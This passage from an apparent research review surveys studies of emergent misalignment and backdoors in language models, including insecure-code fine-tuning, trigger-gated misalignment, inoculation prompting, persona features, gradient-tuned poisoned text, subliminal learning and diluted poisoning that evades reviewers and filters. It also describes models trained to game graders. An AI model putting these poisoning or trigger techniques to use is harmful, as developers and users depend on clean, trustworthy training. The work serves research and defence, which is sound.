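The experiment with command-line agents could not show whether a model tracks the purpose behind a text, because a file path looks the same whatever its owner intends. An earlier experiment comes closer to showing this, because it changed the stated purpose of the training examples and kept the answers the same. In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025, later published in *Nature*), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The researchers adapted the examples from the vulnerable-code data of *Sleeper Agents* and at first included no trigger.

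The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that, on questions unrelated to code, the models wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice and behaved deceptively. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

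The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence, which keeps garbled text out of the count. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. But Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the researchers had selected those eight questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

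Nadaf also trained a smaller Qwen model on the insecure code. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice on medicine, law or computer security. The judging models differed, so the rates below are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Trained on | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
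| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Insecure code | 2–5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful advice | 23–27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful advice | 21–27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Harmful advice | 17–28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful advice | 25–35% |

When Vetter and colleagues trained the same four models on good advice about the same topics, the rate never exceeded 0.5%.

### The same code for a security class

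Betley and colleagues made two control datasets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One paired the original requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but rewrote the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as examples for a course on secure programming. The reasons and wording varied. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment.

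The educational version is the most relevant to whether models represent intent. Both insecure datasets train the model to produce the same code and differ only in the request. If insecure code made models hostile just because the two go together in pretraining text, both datasets should have had that effect. The Decoder quotes Owain Evans, one of the researchers: "This suggests intention matters, not just the code."

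However, the new requests changed two things at once by giving an innocent purpose and asking for insecure code. In the original data the assistant harms a user who trusts it, while in the educational data it follows an instruction. The model might therefore have responded only to whether the answer matched the request, and not to the purpose.

The result also depends on the model. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed it in GPT-4.1, but in Nadaf's Qwen2.5-14B the stated purpose made a negligible difference to the finished model's answers. The educational versions gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, slightly more often than the versions trained on unrequested insecure code. Nadaf did find a small difference in the expected direction at the first step of training. For each dataset, Nadaf computed the first update to the model's parameters and measured how far it would favour misaligned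 answers over aligned ones on unrelated questions. The insecure-code update favoured them more than the educational one in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two updates shared. An update from ordinary chat data had a slightly stronger effect in the same direction than the insecure-code update.

### Insecure code behind a trigger

Betley and colleagues also built a version with a backdoor, in which answers contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger. With the trigger, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often than the model trained on insecure code alone. Without the trigger, about 99.9% of its answers were acceptable. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rebuilt this version from 6,000 insecure examples with a trigger and 6,000 secure examples without one, and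 the misalignment again depended on the trigger.

No poisoned example contained a hostile remark, so the trigger switched on behaviour that was absent from the training examples. The sleeper agents, by contrast, were trained on examples of exactly what to write. A developer who checked the insecure-code dataset for hateful or deceptive text would find only faulty code.

The secure examples give the model a contrast to learn from, but they may not be necessary. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) trained three open models only on harmful medical advice, using 1,247 examples in which every request told the model to put its answer between two tags. The models then gave misaligned answers 12% to 23% of the time when a request included that instruction, and at most 1% of the time when it didn't. The separation was weaker for financial advice,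 where the rate without the instruction was between 6% and 16%.

Saxena then reworded the trigger. In a Qwen model, the rate fell from 21.8% with the original instruction to 11.2% and 10.0% with two paraphrases. In another, whose training requests had asked for answers beginning "it looks like a duck", the rate was 17.5% with the original phrase and 23.8% when "looks" was changed to "quacks". These results show that the models didn't need the exact wording. Saxena concludes that they had learned the trigger's meaning, but a model that responded to one distinctive word could have produced the same results, because both paraphrases still named the tags and every variant of the other phrase still mentioned a duck.

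### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside GPT-4o to find out why training on faulty code can also make a model hostile. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and researchers interpret it from the texts that activate it most.

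Wang and colleagues started with 2.1 million features and took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after training on bad answers. They steered the model along each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and also on prompts that try to get round a model's refusals by giving it a role to play. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

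On their account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, which also brings out the rest of their behaviour. After reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code, some reasoning models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. This account helps explain why the effect is so broad, since the examples need only select a character that the model can already produce.

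Later work largely confirms that such features have a causal role. Vetter and colleagues found features for role-play, sarcasm and manipulation that became more active after fine-tuning in all four of their models. About a fifth of the candidate features they tested could induce misalignment. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning, while randomly chosen features almost never had an effect. The increase in a feature's activity did not predict how well steering with it would work, so a large change after training is poor evidence that a feature causes misalignment.

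Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for text that activated the causal features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. In the agent experiments, by contrast, prose had planted behaviour better than dialogues. Changing a model's persona may depend more on the assistant giving the bad answers, but they could not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of the machine-written style.

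Wang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers, which differ in content as well as in apparent purpose. Nadaf controlled for this better by having the model read identical answers after a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious. The differences in activations defined a small set of directions, much of it shared across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions from the prompt comparison to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

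The model had a state that varied with the description of the speaker even when the answer stayed the same, and changing that state changed the model's behaviour. This is good evidence that the model represents a persona, but a persona is a way of behaving and need not represent why a user wants something. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been no bad behaviour left to generalise.

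The Alignment Forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that fine-tuning adds no harmful character and only breaks the controls that developers had trained into the model. Wang and colleagues' results count against a simple version of this. They used a GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it too became broadly misaligned only after training on bad answers. The Decoder also reports Evans as saying that the insecure-code model still rejected malicious requests much more often than a model whose refusals had been removed. However, Vetter and colleagues found that harmful training weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's identity, and that strengthening such features reduced misalignment, so weakened controls may be part of the cause.

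*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training may instead damage a model's ability to keep its personas distinct. It proposes repeating the training without letting the model's questionnaire answers in other personas change, to see whether the assistant still becomes harmful. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) favours a change of character as the explanation, because the models it studied kept their general abilities and misbehaved coherently.

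### Requesting the bad behaviour

Tan and colleagues turned the lesson of the educational dataset into a method called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when the model is in use. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

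The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" had a similar effect, greatly reducing the emergent misalignment that came from training on insecure code and on examples of cheating on tasks. Training GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also made it misaligned, and the prompt reduced that too. The models trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

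This changes how we should read the educational control. An openly malicious instruction prevents the spread of misalignment, so an innocent purpose can't be essential. What the two have in common is that they lead the model to expect the bad answer. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea as

A = log π₀(y | x, Cₛ) − log π₀(y | x, C₀),

where π₀ gives probabilities under the model before training, x is the request, y is the answer, Cₛ is the context with the added instruction and C₀ is the context without it. If the instruction raises the probability of a bad answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, then A is ln 100, or about 4.6. The larger A is, the less the model has to change to produce the answer, and the less reason training gives it to become worse in general.

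The instruction's meaning matters. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction describing a model whose code often contains subtle errors prevented most of the misalignment. A closely matched instruction with no mention of errors did not, and neither did a meaningless string.

But an arbitrary name or token can serve in place of a stated purpose, provided that earlier training has linked it to the behaviour. In another experiment, they first taught a Qwen model to answer in Spanish whenever its system prompt was "You are Bob". That prompt could then inoculate the model against Spanish in later training. A similar link between the name Alice and capital letters worked less well. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a larger scale in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model and trained the model on 300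 million tokens of documents explaining that AI systems may misbehave in the context the token marks. When they later trained the model on risky advice in that context, misalignment on other subjects averaged 17%, compared with 41% for a model that had seen similar system prompts but not the documents.

### When the misalignment returns

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether these methods remove the misalignment or only restrict when it appears. They added cues from the training data to the usual questions, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string. Similar cues had raised the rate from 20% to 65% in the original GPT-4o experiment. They call it conditional misalignment when a model behaves well on ordinary questions but badly on questions with such cues. The last row of the table comes from *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon,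 Mammeri and colleagues, 2026).

| Model and training | Ordinary questions | With a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% | Request mentions a class |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Python string |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | Python string |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | Near 0% | 0.4% | Python string |
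| Qwen2.5-7B, harmful advice with inoculation | 1.2% | 48.1% | The inoculation prompt |

Mixing in helpful chat hid the misalignment, while a long block of helpful chat afterwards nearly removed it. Clean data likewise hardly affected the refusal backdoors when it was mixed in, but could erase them when it came in a separate block at the end. Because mixing can hide misalignment, tests without a cue can make a dataset look safer than it is. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code was insecure, although the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%. Dubiński and colleagues' models, also at 5%, gave misaligned answers to questions with a coding cue.

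The first row bears most directly on intent. GPT-4.1 became more misaligned when the test request included statements that the answer was for a class, would contain no intentional errors and was for legitimate purposes. Models trained on secure code did not. Where this effect occurs, the innocent purpose is acting as a trigger, whereas a model that had learned to behave badly only for bad purposes should have been safest with this request. The effect is modest, and GPT-4o hardly showed it, with a rate of 0.3%.

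Inoculated models provide similar evidence. The 48.1% is unsurprising by itself, because that cue is a request for malice. But Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could also bring back misalignment after inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with "You are a direct, honest assistant", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on harmless biographical facts from which it could learn a villainous persona, and inoculated it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Telling the trained model never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back, though results varied widely between training runs.

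These prompts share little with the training prompt beyond their form or a few words, but text matching alone does not fully explain their effect. Kwon and colleagues gave inoculated Qwen models a range of system prompts and recorded their activations just before each answer. The closer these activations were to those from inoculated training examples, the more misaligned the answers were, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model. For a standard measure of similarity in the prompts' meaning, the correlation was only 0.67. Nobody altered the activations to see whether the answers would change, so this result is only a correlation. The same method predicted the return of capital letters after inoculation, with a correlation of 0.90. Capital letters have no purpose behind them, so a shared internal state need not represent intent.

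Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. This fits most of the evidence. The meaning of a request affects how far the model's general behaviour shifts during training, as the failure of the matched instruction shows. But the remaining behaviour becomes tied to loose features of the context, which can include an innocent purpose or even a warning. The stated purpose seems to work partly through its meaning during training, and afterwards more like a cue for the behaviour.

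If so, inoculation should leave less of a backdoor when the instruction already accounts for nearly everything in the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. After GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt, that prompt produced misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included written reasoning cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of that drop remained when the researchers deleted the reasoning and left only its empty markers, so the content of the reasoning can't account for all of it.

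The composition of the data also matters. In *Homeopathic Learning*, adding clean examples raised misalignment under an inoculation prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation prompt as a learned trigger and trains the model to give its normal answers even when the prompt appears again. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with a trained label that a user can't type. None of 1,040 typed prompts put a Qwen model into the internal state that the label produced, and on examples of cheating, no typed prompt restored much of the behaviour. The method failed on two other tasks. In one, the label itself acted as an instruction to be mean, even in models never trained on the bad examples.

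## Backdoors inferred from examples that never show them

In the insecure-code backdoor, every poisoned example contained the trigger, but none showed the hostility. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) describes backdoors whose working trigger is also missing from the training data. In the paper's first, simpler experiments, a narrow set of harmless examples changed how a model behaved on almost everything.

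### Bird names and biographical facts

The first dataset used 208 names of American birds from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. Each example paired a request for a bird species with one of these names as the answer. After fine-tuning on them, GPT-4.1 answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by citing the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. Training on current bird names did not have this effect, so it came from the age of the names rather than the subject of birds.

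The effect was much weaker in open-weight models. *Homeopathic Learning* found the same when it trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it on 600 examples in which a user called Michael was answered with an outdated name. At most 10% of the models' later answers to Michael showed a 19th-century persona, but adding examples with current names made the persona far more common.

The second dataset consisted of 90 questions and answers giving facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner, each of them harmless and true of many other people. After training on them, GPT-4.1 took on his persona and gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The researchers then put the 90 facts in a distinctive format and added about 3,000 clean examples that the model had written itself. With this mix, the persona appeared only when a prompt used that format. The poisoned examples made up 2.9% of the data,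 and a reviewer reading them one at a time would have found nothing objectionable.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, repeated this experiment with GPT-4.1. They asked the trained model five questions about itself, such as its name and its mother's name, 20 times each. After two passes through the 90 facts, 71% of its answers matched Hitler's, and after five passes 99% did. In a version with a trigger tag, 60% matched when the tag was present.

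They also put the facts into the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B without fine-tuning it. The model answered as Hitler half the time after about six facts and almost always after fifteen. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. Since no parameter had changed, the model must already have been able to identify Hitler from such facts and imitate him.

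Berczi and colleagues describe both routes with one formula:

log O(persona | data) = log O(persona) + Δ₁ + Δ₂,

where O is the odds that the model adopts the persona, Δ₁ is the evidence from fine-tuning and Δ₂ is the evidence in the prompt. Suppose each fact is five times as likely under the Hitler persona as under the model's usual one. If the facts count independently, six of them multiply the odds by 5⁶, or about 15,600, which takes a persona from very unlikely to even odds. This is how facts that prove little separately can settle the matter together.

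The formula also fits the results when Berczi and colleagues tried to reverse the fine-tuning with prompts full of ordinary assistant answers. The prompts recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes of fine-tuning but only 14% after five, when there was more evidence to outweigh. In the tagged model, ordinary answers with the tag cut the persona rate from 60% to zero. With untagged answers the rate rose to 72%, though with 100 answers per setting the rise could be chance. Evidence from tagged and untagged text seems to count separately, so ordinary examples that lack the trigger do little against the backdoor.

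### A trigger that no example contains

In both of these experiments, the examples at least suggested the persona that appeared. The inductive backdoors in *Weird Generalization* produced behaviour that the examples did not cover, or that went against what they suggested.

One experiment used the Terminator films. In the first film, set in 1984, a machine arrives to kill the heroine. In the sequel, set in 1995, a machine of the same type protects her son. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the protective machine's goals and then told it that the year was 1984. It adopted the goals of the machine in the first film, although the training data included neither that year nor any malevolent goal.

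The other experiment used US presidents. Each training prompt contained a code that looked like random digits but concealed a president's number in the historical order, and the answer was in that president's manner. The researchers left the codes and answers for Barack Obama and Donald Trump out of the training data, then tested whether the model would respond to those codes in the right persona. It did in some training runs but never learned to in others. In the successful runs, its accuracy on the missing presidents rose abruptly during training.

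A model that had only memorised pairs of trigger and output would have no stored output for 1984 or for the missing codes. Using the output for the closest trigger would not work either. Every year in the Terminator examples was paired with protective goals, so the closest match would give the opposite of what the model did. The codes closest to the missing ones stand for other presidents. To name the right president, the model has to find the digits that matter, read them as a position in the sequence of presidents, and supply the person at that position.

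This rules out pairs memorised in fine-tuning, but not associations learned in pretraining. The web contains a lot of text that mentions the Terminator, 1984 and killing together. Fine-tuning may only have led the model to speak as the character, and the year may then have prompted the text that usually accompanies it. That would still be a surface association, with an intermediate step. An invented film would make a better test. Researchers could teach the model the plot in separate documents, fine-tune it only on the character's benevolent behaviour, and vary how often the documents mention the character's malevolent acts close to the year in which they occur. If the result depended on how often the two appeared close together, association would be the better explanation.

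Berczi and colleagues' results with prompts suggest that fine-tuning may not have to add much. With a single example from the Terminator dataset in the prompt and the year given as 1984, GPT-4.1 answered as the killer about 44% of the time. With more examples, the rate levelled off at 70% to 79%. When the year was given as 1995, the rate stayed between about 2% and 8%. Llama was less affected, reaching about 30% after 32 examples. A simpler version of the presidents test also worked, with 40% to 60% of answers fitting the intended president or period after 32 examples.

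### What the model must already know

Each experiment leaves a gap in the training data that only earlier knowledge can fill.

| Training examples | Missing from them | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| 208 outdated bird names | Any mention of a period | When people used those names |
| 90 biographical facts | The person's name and views | Whom the facts fit, and what he believed |
| A protective machine's goals | The year 1984 and any wish to kill | The plots of the films |
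| Codes and answers for some presidents | The other presidents' codes and answers | The order of the presidents and how each one speaks |

This kind of generalisation almost disappears when the answers are arbitrary. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on pairs of terms and identifiers from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of biological functions. Nobody could work out an identifier from its term. After fine-tuning, the model gave the right identifier for 5.8% (about 22) of 379 terms that were kept out of training and that it had got wrong beforehand. Its success rate was negligible on the 338 terms whose identifiers it had never produced before fine-tuning, even when its answers were sampled with a lot of randomness. Nearly all the successes therefore came from the other 41 terms, whose identifiers the model had already partly learned.

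But a model can infer a fact from its prompt and still fail to use it. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, took snapshots of open models during pretraining and gave them 90 to 102 facts about each of six historical figures in the prompt. After two trillion tokens, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 consistently identified Hitler about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on questions that needed a further step, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one snapshot to the next, while scores on common benchmarks stayed steady.

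Fine-tuning was just as erratic, with the same insecure code making some snapshots more misaligned and others slightly safer. Averaging several snapshots reduced the swings in a related test but did not remove them. Whether one of these effects appears in a single open model is therefore weak evidence about whether it will appear in others.

Berczi and colleagues propose a further condition, that the persona must be coherent and well represented in pretraining data. They base this on three other datasets from *Weird Generalization*, which list outdated bird names, German cities and Israeli dishes. Prompts with up to 90 examples from any one of these produced essentially no persona. The condition explains the difference between a famous man's biography and a list of dishes, but it fits the birds less well. Fine-tuning on the bird names did give GPT-4.1 a 19th-century persona, so that persona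 was available in at least one model. Fine-tuning can evidently bring out some things that prompting can't, so the two are only partly interchangeable.

### Side effects found by search

Until recently, researchers had only a few dozen datasets with effects this unexpected, each built by hand or found by accident. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) automated the search. For each of eight behaviours, including a 19th-century persona, the system generated or selected sets of about 150 prompts and answers, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on them and kept those that raised the behaviour above its normal rate. Language models also judged whether the data looked like ordinary training data and whether a reader could guess the effect. This produced 6,575 datasets. One consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model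 trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised.

Of these datasets, 72% also worked on all five other models the team tried, which came from the Qwen and Llama families. For the 19th-century persona, the figure was 85%. So open models can adopt such personas, despite the weak bird-name results. However, a dataset counted as working if it raised the behaviour by any statistically significant amount. Many effects were modest, and some disappeared when the team trained on the same data again.

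People were poor at predicting the effects. When 21 machine-learning researchers read the data and chose a behaviour they thought it would induce, they were right in 63% of cases. Guessing would have been right in 50%, because most datasets induced several behaviours. The best language model was right in 86%. A developer who relies on people to read the training data will miss most effects of this kind.

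None of these datasets was built to have a trigger, so they are not examples of backdoors. They are also poor evidence that models infer a persona from meaning, because a search keeps any data that works, including data that works through some quirk of the model. When all three language models used as auditors had failed to guess a dataset's effect, the effect appeared in all five other models 53% of the time, compared with 84% when the auditors had predicted it. This gap hints that some of the datasets worked through such quirks.

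### Asking a model about its backdoor

If a model can draw a general conclusion from narrow examples, it might also be able to state that conclusion. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, January 2025) tested this on models fine-tuned on examples of a behavior but no description of it. A model trained to prefer risky bets described itself as a risk-taker, and one trained on insecure code said its code was insecure.

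The results for backdoors were more mixed. The researchers trained models whose behaviour depended on a trigger, then asked them, without showing the trigger, whether their behaviour depended on one. The backdoored models answered yes more often than control models that had seen the same trigger with no consistent link to the behaviour. But when asked what the trigger was, they could not produce it.

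Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, attribute this to the reversal curse, in which a model trained that A leads to B tends not to learn that B comes from A. A backdoored model is trained to produce the behaviour when given the trigger, but not to produce the trigger when given the behaviour. One remedy is to add reversed copies of the training examples, in which the answer comes first and the model has to supply the prompt. In *Tell me about yourself*, this enabled GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to produce the trigger when shown the planted behaviour.

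The method hardly worked for smaller models. Shen and colleagues backdoored an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write vulnerable code. They scored the models' guesses at the trigger from 0 to 1 by overlap with the true one, and took the best of up to 200 guesses. Both models scored 0 after ordinary poisoning, and 0.02 and 0.042 with reversed examples. This test was harder than the earlier one because the models were given a request but no example of the planted behaviour.

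The team then added reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, the system attached it to ten prompts, and the model received a reward if it misbehaved, with larger rewards for shorter guesses. After a period with little progress, the model abruptly began to name its trigger. This is useful to a defender who knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and further training with the recovered triggers cut the attack success rate by an average of 73% across five kinds of backdoor. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the model was rewarded when a guess worked and so may have found its trigger by trial and error, as an outside search program would.

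Even the successful self-reports may have a simpler mechanism than they seem to. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the experiments without triggers and found that they could produce the self-reports by adding one fixed direction to a model's activations. With the best direction, a model described its code as insecure in 87% of answers, compared with 85% after minimal fine-tuning. The directions for risky bets and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and swapping them produced the right self-description only 10% to 22% of the time.

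Some of the questions were as simple as whether the model preferred risk or safety. A direction that makes everything related to risk more likely would change both the model's bets and its answer to that question, without the model examining its own behaviour. It is harder to explain a model's report that its behaviour depends on a trigger in this way, because the direction would have to represent a condition as well as a theme. Bozoukov and colleagues did not test that case.

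### Text optimised to plant an absent trigger

A model can learn to respond to a trigger that is missing from its training data without inferring the trigger from what the data means. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. Its method is meant to let the owner of a dataset prove that someone trained a model on it. The owner plants a secret prompt and a secret response, both random strings of tokens, without including that pair anywhere in the data.

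Every training text pushes a model's parameters in some direction. The researchers calculated the push that the secret pair would give if the model trained on it, then adjusted other texts, token by token, until their push pointed the same way. They maximised the cosine similarity

cos(∇ log p(y | x), ∇ log p(z)),

where x is the secret prompt, y is the secret response, z is the poisoned text and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. A value of 1 would mean that training on z moves the parameters in exactly the direction that training on the secret would. Wallace and colleagues had used a related search in 2020 to poison a film-review classifier without mentioning the trigger, but Bouaziz and colleagues did it in pretraining, with models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

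In one test, researchers made 32 poisoned texts for each of four secrets and scattered copies through the five billion tokens used to train a 360-million-parameter model. The copies made up 0.003% of those tokens, or about 150,000. The researchers then gave the model each secret prompt and checked whether the secret token was among its 20 most likely next tokens, which would happen by chance about once in 2,500 attempts. An unpoisoned model would match the result with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, with four secret responses of five tokens each, the probability was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

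These tiny probabilities show that the secret had an effect, but they don't measure how reliable the backdoor was. A token can be among the 20 most likely without the model ever choosing it. Putting the secret directly into the data also worked better. Still, in the sample outputs that Bouaziz and colleagues show, a poisoned model gave the secret response only after the secret prompt. The texts also worked on models that started from different random parameters than those used to design them, and on models of other sizes.

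The training data in *Winter Soldier* did not contain the complete pair of secret prompt and response, only some of its pieces. For example, the poisoned text shown in the paper repeats several words from the secret prompt. These pieces alone do not explain the result. When the researchers instead inserted matching pairs of tokens from the prompt and the response into random text, the best probability they reached was only about 10⁻⁴.

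The model could not have inferred a random string from meaning, so a trigger's absence from the training data doesn't by itself show that a model inferred it. The case for inference in *Weird Generalization* is that the missing behaviour fits what the model knows. The model's behaviour matched the plot of the Terminator film, although nobody had tuned the training examples against a model's gradients.

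Rewording the examples is one way to tell the two apart. Examples that work through their meaning should still work after translation into another language, whereas text tuned token by token should lose most of its effect. The two kinds of data also need different defences. A standard quality filter rejected all the *Winter Soldier* texts, which read as gibberish, but a list of birds or a remark about Wagner should pass.

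## Clean data that makes a backdoor appear

The *Winter Soldier* texts could plant a secret they never contained because researchers had tuned them using a model's gradients. Untuned text can also pass on a behaviour it never mentions, if a model with that behaviour wrote it. Cloud and colleagues identified this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the Cloud team's main experiment. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers filtered out anything that referred to owls. They then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same original model, on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. Code and written reasoning also passed on such preferences, but mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

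Blank and colleagues explain this through steering. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training on those numbers gives the student a similar shift, which affects its answers about animals. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. The student did pick it up when they dropped the instruction and steered the teacher along the direction instead. Different models represent the same preference along different directions, which would explain why the effect rarely crosses from one model to another.

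A teacher model can also pass on a backdoor this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then fine-tuned students on about 90,000 of its number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names. The rate was 20.2% for female names absent from the teacher's training data, so the trigger was not limited to the names used in training. However, these students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. A student trained only on the numbers themselves needed 4.5 million sequences and peaked at 17.0%.

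### Number lists for Michael

*Homeopathic Learning* also uses number lists, but it includes the trigger in the training examples and leaves out only the target behaviour. The teacher, Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German, wrote the poisoned examples by continuing lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model without the instruction wrote the clean examples, for users with other names or no name. The researchers kept only responses that were plain lists of integers, so no response contained a German word. They fine-tuned students on these examples, then gave the students ordinary requests, such as to tell a short story, with and without the name Michael.

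| Poisoned lists | Clean lists | Training steps | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | None | About 400 | 0% |
| 5,000 | None | 8,210 | 0% |
| 100,000 | None | 7,820 | At most 4.0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 8,210 | 72.0% |
| 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,204 | 84.0% |

Adding 100,000 clean lists therefore produced a strong backdoor from poisoned lists that did nothing by themselves. The students never answered in German when the user had a different name or no name. The paper's title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

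In the second and third rows of the table, neither twenty times as many steps nor twenty times as many poisoned lists produced the backdoor, so the larger mixture's success was not due only to more training. The few German answers in the third row were about as common for names the student had never seen as for Michael. In the last row the student saw each list only once, so it did not need repetition.

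The researchers also held the total at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate was 0% when no lists were poisoned, rose to 58.7% when 30% were, and fell back to 0% when all were. A second set of runs showed the same rise and fall, but the rate at 30% was only 36.7% and the peak came at 35%, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain. The smaller Gemma-3-4b-it showed the same pattern with 30,000 lists.

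### Birds, cheating and digits

Three further experiments used no teacher, so the effect isn't confined to subliminal learning. Each compares poisoned examples alone with a mixture.

| Experiment | Trigger | Target behaviour | Poisoned data alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated bird names | Michael | 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Cheating on tasks | Inoculation prompt | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
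| Handwritten digits | White corner patch | Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Qwen3-8B reached the 71.9% for bird names after the researchers added 20,000 current names, given to James or Alice. That figure probably overstates how often a full persona appeared. A language model judged the answers. When the researchers checked 220 positive verdicts from related Gemma runs by hand, they found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. The rest often contained old-fashioned fragments, although these too appeared only for Michael.

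The cheating experiment kept every training set at 970 examples of short tasks and replaced some poisoned examples with clean ones. In the poisoned examples, the assistant exploited how its answer would be graded, under an inoculation prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. A student trained on 970 poisoned examples was hardly more misaligned under that prompt than the original model, which scored 4.3%. The mixture in the table had 194 poisoned examples and 776 honest answers, and the student trained on it stayed at 4.5% under an ordinary assistant prompt.

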